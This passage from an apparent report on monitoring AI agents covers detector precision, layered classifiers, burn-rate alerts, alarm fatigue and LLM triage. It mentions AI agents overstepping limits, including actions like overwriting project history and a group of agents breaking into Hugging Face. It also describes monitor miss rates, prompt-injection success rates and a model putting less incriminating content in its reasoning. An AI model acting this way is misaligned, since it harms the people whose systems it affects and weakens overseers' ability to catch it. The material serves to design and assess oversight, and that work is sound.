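The agent service has 20,000 sessions a day, of which 2 contain a serious violation. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless sessions:

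*true alerts = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day*

*false alerts = 19,998 × 0.01 = 200 a day*

*precision = 1.9 ÷ 201.9 = 0.9%*

The detector classifies 99% of sessions correctly, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false, because harmless sessions outnumber violations 10,000 to one. Even with 100% recall, precision would be only about 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the rate of violations.

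Precision depends as much on how common violations are in the service as on the detector. If one session in 100 contained a violation, the same detector would raise 190 true and 198 false alerts a day, a precision of 49%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the share of violations in the test data.

### Adding a second check

A common remedy is to have a slower, more careful check examine whatever the detector flags, and to alert a person only if both agree. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones:

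| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1.9 | 200 | 0.9% | 95% |
| Detector and second check | 1.7 | 4 | 30% | 85.5% |

A person can properly investigate six alerts a day, but at that volume the service misses one violation every three and a half days instead of one every ten. The service should keep the sessions that the second check dismissed so that reviewers can read a sample of them.

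Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measurements from a real system of this kind. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, it runs commands without asking the user, but a language model checks the riskier ones first. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and a slower check then reasons through the commands that the filter flagged.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. The slower check therefore kept about 5% of the false alerts and 89% of the true ones. In the agent service, a second check with the same rates would leave 1.7 true and about 9 false alerts a day, a precision of 15%. The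 full system's miss rate is uncertain because the sample is small: 9 misses out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

Checking in two stages also saves computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version, the fast classifier cost about a third as much to run as the slow one, and passed on about 10% of traffic:

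*cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43*

Together, the two classifiers used 43% as much compute as running the slow one on everything, and the fast one accounted for 77% of that. The researchers then replaced the fast classifier with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the protected model already produces while writing its answer. A probe uses almost no compute, so the total, as a share of running the slow classifier on everything, fell to roughly the share of traffic the probe passed on.

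That share was about 5.5% in a trial on live Claude traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, the agent service would have 10 flagged sessions a day. The researchers do not report how many flags were correct, so the flag rate measures only workload.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

The second check has to be measured on sessions that the detector has already flagged. These sessions are unusual ones, such as database clean-ups, bulk exports and authorised security tests, and the second check is likely to flag many of them as well. If the two have false-positive rates of 1% and 2% on ordinary sessions, multiplying the rates gives an estimate of four false alerts a day and a precision of 30%. If the second check actually keeps 20% of the detector's false alerts, there are 40 a day and precision is 4%.

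Anthropic's two stages use the same model with nearly the same instructions, so their errors are probably related. The 0.4% figure already reflects this because Anthropic measured the two stages together.

Some operators run two detectors on everything and alert if either one fires, to raise recall. This helps less if both tend to miss the same violations. If one detector misses 5% of violations and the other misses 10%, and their misses are independent, only 0.5% go undetected. But if the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses, 5% go undetected and the weaker one adds no recall.

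Detectors that work in different ways seem to share fewer mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two language-model classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain weapons information. The two classifiers' scores were more closely related to each other than to the probe's. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

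People and software can also miss the same dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers rejected 143, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Of the 116 that auto mode allowed, the testers rejected only 6, compared with about 16 at their overall rejection rate of 13.6%. Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

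### Alerts on rates

Some events are too minor to raise an alert on their own but matter when they become frequent. One refused command needs only a log entry, but hundreds in an hour may mean that an update has broken the permission settings or that a malicious web page is misdirecting many agents.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its *Site Reliability Workbook*, bases such alerts on how quickly a service uses up the failures it can tolerate. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the allowed one, so a burn rate of 1 uses the budget in exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. A burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 2% of it:

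*14.4 × 1 ÷ 720 = 0.02*

The agent service runs 20,000 sessions a day with 50 commands each, or a million commands a day. Suppose the company tolerates one refused command in 1,000, which gives it a budget of 30,000 refusals over 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, the permission check refuses 1.44% of commands. The service runs about 41,700 commands an hour, so that is 600 refusals an hour, or 2% of the budget.

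The table applies Google's suggested starting values to the service:

| Outcome | Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Refusals in the long window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 600 |
| Page | 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 1,500 |
| Ticket | 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 3,000 |
| Ticket | 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 3,000 |

An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the limit in both the one-hour and the five-minute windows. If only the five-minute window were used, 50 refusals would be enough to page someone, although they use less than 0.2% of the budget. With the one-hour window alone, the alert could stay on for most of an hour after a repair, because the old refusals would still count towards the average. In an example from Google, where 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the alert starts after about five minutes and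 stops five minutes after the failures end.

Requiring errors to persist for a set time before alerting is a poor substitute for the two windows. Google describes a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alert that requires ten continuous minutes of errors never fires, even though each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

Burn-rate alerts suit frequent, minor events. If the agent service tolerated one serious violation a month, the first violation would use the whole error budget, and the alert would arrive after the harm. Google has a milder version of this problem in services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour and a target of 99.9%, a single failed request uses 13.9% of the budget and pages someone, even though the failure may be insignificant.

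The robots' near misses are also too rare for this method. If the company sets the allowed rate at the usual 14 a week, or one every four working hours, a burn rate of 14.4 means about four near misses in one working hour. Gradually wearing brakes would not cause such a jump, so the CUSUM chart is the better tool. The three-day ticket rule is too sensitive. Six near misses in three days is normal, so the rule would be above its limit more than a third of the time by chance.

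Very strict targets leave too little time for any alert. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, which is shorter than the gap between readings in many monitoring systems. Google deals with this by making a total outage very unlikely, for example by giving a new version to 1% of users first. If the new version fails for all of that 1%, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

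### Comparing detectors

The operator must also choose which kind of detector raises each alert. The table compares what to expect from four kinds in general, though a particular product may differ.

| Detector | Delay | Cost | Precision | Explanation for the person alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Milliseconds | Almost none | High if the rule describes a clear violation | The rule itself |
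| Anomaly detector | Minutes to days, while data accumulate | Low | Low where normal behaviour keeps changing | Which measurement was unusual |
| Probe | Almost none | Almost none, but needs access to the model's internal numbers | Usually needs a second check | A score |
| Language-model monitor | About a second to a minute | One or more model calls per check | Depends on its instructions and on how rare violations are | A written reason, which may be wrong |

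Fixed rules should handle whatever they can describe exactly, such as a ban on deleting backups. They fail when a harmless-looking permission covers too much. Users of Claude Code can set rules that always allow certain commands, and some of these rules allow any command that runs Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to its classifier. Auto mode still follows narrow rules, such as permission to run a tool that formats code.

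An anomaly detector is a weak basis for a page because it detects unusual behavior without identifying a problem. If a page reports only that an agent has run 90 commands instead of the usual 40, the engineer still has to find out whether anything is wrong. Google avoids systems that learn their own thresholds, except for simple rules that detect sudden changes in the number of requests. Those rules are specific, and their alerts are quick to verify. For most other anomalies, a ticket or a place in the review sample is enough.

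Probes take the least computation of any method for checking text as a model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a large open model would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate language model would need about 8 billion. A probe reads the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents its model from another firm usually can't build one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a slower classifier to check everything that scores above one threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers Google's models, describes a design with two thresholds, in which only text with an uncertain score between them goes to a language model that needs more computation.

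A language-model monitor assesses what log entries mean and produces a written reason for its assessment. The written reason saves the engineer time, as long as the engineer checks it against the log.

AI companies differ on what such a monitor should read. Anthropic's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own text and the results of its commands so that neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page can influence the monitor. Including the removed text made the monitor perform worse on Anthropic's test set. The monitor for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, also reads the agent's reasoning, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Reasoning can reveal an intention before any harmful command appears. However, OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating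 information in its reasoning, so the monitor should not depend on that reasoning.

### Checks before, during and after the agent's work

A monitor can check each action before it happens, run alongside the agent, or read the whole session afterwards. The delay figures here are invented for a 15-minute session with 50 commands.

| When the check runs | Delay to legitimate work | Harm it can let through |
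|---|---|---|
| Before each action | 46 seconds per session | Only the actions that it wrongly approves |
| Alongside the agent | None, unless it pauses the agent | Anything the agent does before the monitor reacts |
| After the session | None | Everything in that session, and in others that start before the check |

The 46-second delay is about 5% of the session. This estimate is based on a fast filter that takes half a second per command and a slower check that takes five seconds for each of the 8.5% of commands that the filter flags. Claude Code reduces the delay by skipping the classifier for actions that only read files and for edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo.

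Running the monitor alongside the agent avoids the delay but gives less protection. The agent in this example sends a command every 18 seconds, so if the monitor takes 30 seconds to check a harmful command, that command will have finished and one or two more will have followed it. OpenAI's monitor for Astra runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation by itself, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it does. A similar monitor inside the company pages staff who can stop the work. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the Astra monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the agent, because nothing links the separate requests into one conversation.

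OpenAI uses a different arrangement for text that could be dangerous in itself. In higher-risk uses, when a detector reacts to the model's internal numbers, the system withholds the rest of the answer until a separate check has decided whether the answer is harmful. This delays only the suspicious answers.

Checking a session only after it ends can also let harm spread to other sessions. If the check finishes 30 minutes after a 15-minute session ends, a violation in the first minute goes unnoticed for nearly 45 minutes. The service starts about 625 other sessions in that time, so a faulty update that causes a violation in 1% of sessions would cause about six more violations.

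The timing of a check also determines how many false positives the operator can accept. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4%, a million commands a day would produce 4,000 false blocks. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous and the system caught 83% of them, only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. No team could keep up if every block paged a person. Auto mode can still work with this many false blocks because each block goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Auto mode involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

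A false stop does more harm when nobody is there to reverse it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the paused action and continue. A task running through the API just stops, so one interrupted at midnight may not resume until morning.

Most published results for agents concern checks before an action:

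| Who measured | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Auto mode on 52 real dangerous actions | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Auto mode on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| A research vendor for Anthropic, August 2026 | Auto mode on 1,053 dangerous commands | 116 missed (11%) |
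| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, July 2026 | 720 prompt injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 137 succeeded without automatic review, 42 with it |

Anthropic measured or paid for all of these, including the test of its competitor OpenAI's review feature. OpenAI has since released a new version of that feature. Trajectory Labs also made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when nothing checked the models' actions.

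The 52 real actions are probably the best guide to an agent that goes too far while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. For the worst actions, an operator can require explicit approval every time instead of relying on the classifier to judge whether the user agreed.

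Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each action, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

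The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A check before each action also misses harm that is visible only across several actions. An agent might send a customer list to an outside address in 50 short messages, each of which looks like ordinary correspondence. A check of the whole session can compare all 50. The agent service therefore needs to apply fixed rules and a classifier before any command that cannot be undone, run a monitor that can pause the agent while it works, and check the full record when the session ends.

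## Alert fatigue: causes, evidence and remedies

Every check an operator adds can send more alerts to the same few people. Alert fatigue has three causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. People may get more alerts than they have time to examine. They may have enough time but stop believing the alerts because almost all of them are false. A normally quiet system may also send hundreds of alerts within minutes, usually when something has gone badly wrong.

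| Cause | What to measure | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Hours needed to handle a day's alerts, compared with the hours staff have | Fewer alerts, faster handling, more staff | Higher precision with the same number of alerts |
| Distrust | Precision, and how quickly people dismiss alerts | More precise alerts, with the evidence attached | More staff |
| Floods | Alerts in the busiest ten minutes | Grouping, and machines that can stay safe without an answer | A lower daily average |

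### Counting the hours

The agent service's detector raises about 202 alerts a day, of which about two are real. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each:

*202 × 10 ÷ 60 = 34 hours a day*

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts can handle 36, so the service needs six reviewers. With the second check, about 6 alerts a day reach a person, who can review them in one hour.

| | Detector alone | With second check |
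|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 202 | 6 |
| Review time a day | 34 hours | 1 hour |
| Reviewers needed | 6 | 1, for an hour |
| False alerts for each true one | about 105 | about 2 |

Six reviewers would be busy for 94% of their time, so the team would fall behind whenever one of them was ill. Three reviewers could examine 108 alerts a day properly and leave 94 unread, or get through all 202 by spending just over five minutes on each. Managers are less likely to notice rushed reviews than unread alerts, because the queue is still empty every evening.

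### Alarms in intensive care

Some of the most detailed alarm counts come from hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

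Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds and found that 88.8% were false. This figure does not apply to all 2.5 million alarms. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of the alarms they judged, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

Many true alarms were for events that needed no treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, and treatment guidelines recommend treating it in hospital if it lasts at least 30 seconds. The researchers found 168 true alarms for this rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, and 12 of them were for episodes that lasted that long. Those 12 alarms, which sounded among thousands of unimportant ones, came from six patients, five of whom died.

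The study measured how many alarms nurses were exposed to, not how they responded. As evidence of harm, Drew and colleagues cite a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, but a single death cannot show how often this happens. The time alarms take up is easier to estimate, and *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of hospital research, puts it at 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

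### When most alerts are false

Distrust can develop even when there are few alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a West African control centre with a system that warns when two aircraft may come too close. The system gave 315 warnings in 11 months, about one a day, and experts judged 313 of them false. Controllers had little reason to expect a real conflict when a warning appeared, even though they had enough time to check each one.

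False alerts and missed events damage trust in different ways. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes how readily people respond to an alert from how far they rely on the system when it is silent. More false alerts make people less ready to respond, which is the "cry wolf" effect, while more missed events make them rely less on the system's silence and start checking for themselves. Raising the alert threshold to remove false alerts may therefore cause more missed events and weaken that reliance.

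The cry wolf effect does not always appear in real work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five air traffic control facilities. They checked whether each alert was true, whether the aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other. Of the alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more aircraft coming too close to each other.

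One likely reason is that the controllers were already watching the traffic and often acted before the alert sounded. A remote operator watching a robot's camera is in a similar position, but a reviewer of agent transcripts usually opens a transcript only because of an alert. The result also comes from only five facilities, with a false alert rate of 47%, compared with 99% in the agent example. It is good evidence that false alerts need not cause fatigue, but weak evidence that the agent service can tolerate 200 of them a day.

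A supposed false alert may also be a correct detection of something harmless. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The 99% in the title reflects how analysts see their tools, not a count of alarms. The interviewees attributed most supposed false positives to legitimate activity that matched the rule, such as an administrator running an unusual but authorised command.

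A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts, but the agent service can attach context to them, such as a note that the customer has booked a security test for that afternoon. The reviewer must then check that the test is genuine, which takes less time than working out from the transcript why an agent is trying passwords.

Even experienced staff can be right about an alert without being able to say why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small and comes from one centre, but the result suggests that reviewers should not be judged by accuracy alone. In the agent service's queue, where 99%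 of alerts are false, a reviewer could reach 99% accuracy by dismissing every alert unread.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

Even conscientious reviewers can miss violations, because violations are rare and people who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

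The agent detector's precision of 0.9% is close to the rarest condition in that experiment. If reviewers also missed 30% of the real violations among their alerts, the share that someone recognised would be:

*detector alone: 95% × 70% = 67%*

With the second check, 30% of alerts are real. The experiment did not test that rate, but a miss rate of about 10% would lie between its results for one in ten and one in two:

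*with second check: 85.5% × 90% = 77%*

The second check discards some real violations but may still increase the number that people recognise. These figures may not hold for agents, because reading a transcript for ten minutes differs from glancing at a picture. But they show why an operator should measure recall after the human decision as well as at the detector.

### Alarm floods and the process industry's limits

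On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the storm disrupted several units. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid filled a vessel and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The control screens gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms weakened the operators' response.

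In its full investigation report, published in 1997, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Two operators had to deal with them, at an average of one every 2.4 seconds. No amount of trust or training would have let them consider each one. The flood of alarms was only one cause. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a modification that was not properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The lessons the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws from the accident include documenting the response to each alarm and limiting alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor.

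Two documents put numbers on that limit. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates the average number of alarms that one operator receives in normal operation:

| Average rate for one operator | Rating |
|---|---|
| More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

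Similarly, ISA-18.2, an alarm standard from the International Society of Automation, treats about 150 alarms a day per operator position as likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the maximum manageable. A flood begins when one operator gets more than 10 alarms in ten minutes and ends when the number falls below 5. The target is less than 1% of the time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day. If the two operators at Milford Haven had shared the alarms equally, each would have had 125 in ten minutes.

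These limits suit a remote operator who gets short alerts with a known response, such as a robot asking for help at a kerb. They are poorly suited to people who judge transcripts. Six reviewers sharing 202 alerts would each get fewer than six an hour, which EEMUA 191 would rate as very likely acceptable. But each alert takes ten minutes, so the reviewers would have almost no time left.

For transcripts, limiting review hours is better than limiting the number of alerts. If the company wants reviewers to spend at most 70% of their six hours on alerts, each can take 25 a day. A flood also begins at a lower alert rate, because a reviewer who gets more than one transcript in ten minutes falls behind.

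### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis were in the affected area. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer.

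According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests to remote staff out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they worked well in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic signals that had lost power that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

The company and the city later gave their accounts to a state regulator. Waymo (2026) describes the requests and stops, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on emergency services.

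| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
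| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. One car could account for several of these stops, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

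Dispatchers also called the hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's records contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because staff prioritized the emergency over paperwork.

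A smaller warning came six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, admitted at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had not communicated well during the December outage.

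In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, blamed operational management, not the software. He was largely right, since the cars waited as Waymo had designed them to. But a design in which hundreds of cars may need an answer from the company's staff at the same time is itself a risk, however well those staff are managed. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

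The delivery robots can show how much extra staff would help. Suppose that all 200 are out during a power cut, and that each drives for 6 minutes before it reaches a dark crossing and asks for confirmation. Four remote operators take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 8 a minute. A waiting robot can't ask again, so the queue settles at a steady length. As long as the operators are always busy:

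*wait = robots ÷ answers per minute − minutes of driving between requests*

*200 ÷ 8 − 6 = 19 minutes*

Each robot drives for 6 minutes and then waits for 19, so about 150 of the 200 are waiting at any moment. Doubling the staff from four operators to eight cuts the wait to 6.5 minutes, but about 100 robots are still waiting at any moment. If the robots instead send requests at only one crossing in five, they send at most 6.7 a minute, which four operators can handle.

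Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, and its cars use that information at traffic signals that have lost power. A Waymo product director said that cars in such an outage don't need to contact remote staff (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. On the day of the power cut, that alert could have saved at most the 55 minutes between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. Marking the region as soon as the lights failed could have given the company five hours. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge of requests it could handle.

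### Better thresholds and short delays

Adjusting one threshold can remove thousands of alerts. One patient in Drew's study had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's limit was 130. During a six-day stay, the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, a combined 211 an hour. If all of them sounded, this patient accounted for 8% of the audible alarms in the study.

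Raising the limit to 150 would have stopped most of the heart rate alarms, but it would also have hidden a rise from 132 to 145, which might be a sign of bleeding or infection. For the irregular rhythm, Drew and colleagues recommend sounding an alarm only when it starts and when it ends. A robot company could do the same for a known fault, sending one alert when a camera freezes and another when it recovers.

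Delaying alarms briefly filters out events that end by themselves. In one 16-bed unit, monitors raised 6,196 alarms about the ST segment, a part of the heart trace that can shift when the heart muscle lacks blood. Of these alarms, 80% ended within 30 seconds and 91% within a minute, so a one-minute delay would have left 542. The delay would have hidden little that mattered to doctors, who look for shifts lasting at least a minute.

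The same delay could be dangerous for ventricular tachycardia. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms, but staff would have learned of the 12 life-threatening episodes half a minute later. Uber's one-second braking delay created the same problem in a system that had to respond faster. A delay is safe only if it fits within the timing rule. The system should still log the events it removes, since a fault that repeatedly clears after 50 seconds may be getting worse.

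### Grouping related alerts

Grouping alerts with the same cause into a single entry is the main remedy for a flood of alerts, because it reduces the number of decisions without discarding the records. During the power cut, an entry reading "dark signals in this district, 300 cars waiting" would have been more useful to a manager than 300 requests. The agent service could combine 600 refused commands caused by one malicious web page into one alert with a count.

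Grouping alerts can hide one that needs a different response. The Waymo car blocking the ambulance was one of many stopped cars, and it would have looked like the others in a list of requests about traffic lights. Waymo says it has since created a system for prioritizing operational problems. Any grouping rule should separate out an alert with a more serious consequence, even if the cause is the same. Each group should also show whether its count is still rising, so that nobody closes it after seeing only the first few alerts.

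### Muting alerts and removing them

Staff sometimes know that an alert is about to sound for a harmless reason. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a count by Lawless, who sorted 2,176 alarms from one week in a pediatric intensive care unit. He classed 68% as false and 5% as significant because they led to a change in treatment. Another 26% came from staff handling the patient or the equipment. Pausing the alarms for a few minutes during such work could have prevented many of these.

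Muting an alert becomes dangerous when nobody turns it back on. Drew and colleagues note that US health bodies have warned of deaths after staff silenced alarms, and that some staff disable alarms permanently. A mute should expire automatically. For example, a technician who cleans a robot's laser scanner could silence its fault alert for 15 minutes or until the robot moves, whichever comes first. Waymo's power-cut marking also needs an end time. If someone forgets to remove it, cars might cross a single broken traffic light the following week without requesting the confirmation they would normally need.

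Deleting an alert silences it permanently, but may reduce the number of alarms less than expected. Drew's hospital sounded 4,361 alarms for a slower heart rhythm that should not be treated, according to guidelines. None was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest, so removing them seems safe, but they made up only about 1% of audible alarms. Breathing alarms were far more common, at 161,931. The researchers did not judge these individually but often saw flat breathing traces from patients who were breathing adequately. The hospital needs a better way to measure breathing, because deleting these alarms would also remove the warning when a patient really stops breathing.

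An operator should count its alerts by type before deleting any, and then find out why people ignore the most common ones. Fatigue can make people ignore useful alerts, so a lack of response doesn't prove that an alert is useless. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were a nuisance. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so they could have counted alerts about real dangers as nuisances if controllers had ignored them. Checking what happened after each ignored alert is safer than relying on response rates.

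Some alerts that seem useless warn of problems with the monitoring itself. The bedside monitors displayed 538,277 silent messages about a noisy heart signal. If the noise continues, the monitor stops detecting dangerous rhythms. If an agent service hides warnings about slow log delivery, its detector could stop working in the same way. The service could replace the individual warnings with one ticket when more than 1% of logs arrive late, and page someone if logs stop arriving.

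### Rotating reviewers

Attention declines during long, uneventful watches. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. This is a reason to give reviewers other work between sessions, although reading a transcript is more varied than watching a clock hand.

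Rotation doesn't shorten the queue, so it cannot solve an overload, and it doesn't make violations less rare. It can also hide patterns. If one reviewer dismisses a strange file transfer on Monday and another dismisses a similar one on Thursday, neither may realise that both involved the same customer's data. A shared record of dismissed alerts, searchable by customer and agent, reduces this problem.

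### Triage by language models

A language model can serve as the second check on each alert. At the rates Anthropic measured for the slower check in auto mode, about 11 of the agent service's 202 daily alerts would remain, reducing daily review time from 34 hours to just under two. Those rates come from coding agents' commands, so they may differ for a review queue.

The model would also wrongly dismiss a real violation about once every five days, and reviewers would never see it. These violations are hard to find later because only about one in 900 dismissed alerts is real. A reviewer who reads 20 random dismissals a day would need more than four months for a 95% chance of seeing one, and would spend over three hours a day reading. It is more efficient to send every alert about an irreversible action, such as a deletion, straight to a person and to sample the rest.

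The service could also let the model sort the queue without closing any alerts. One reviewer would then spend the six hours reading the 36 highest-ranked alerts, and the rest would remain available in case of a complaint. This uses more staff time than letting the model dismiss alerts, but the reviewer would still see a real violation ranked 25th.

Comparing the model with human reviewers can give a misleading score. If reviewers are right in 83% of cases, as in Moosmann's study, a perfect model would disagree with them 17% of the time and seem wrong. The operator therefore needs to establish the correct answers for a set of alerts by fully investigating them. The set needs to include enough real violations to measure how many the model dismisses.

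## What happens after an alert: escalation, stopping and reporting

An accurate alert does not prevent harm if the person who receives it lets the work continue. This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, before a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the seven weeks before the breach, staff noticed three times that something was wrong.

### Signals and decisions before the Hugging Face breach

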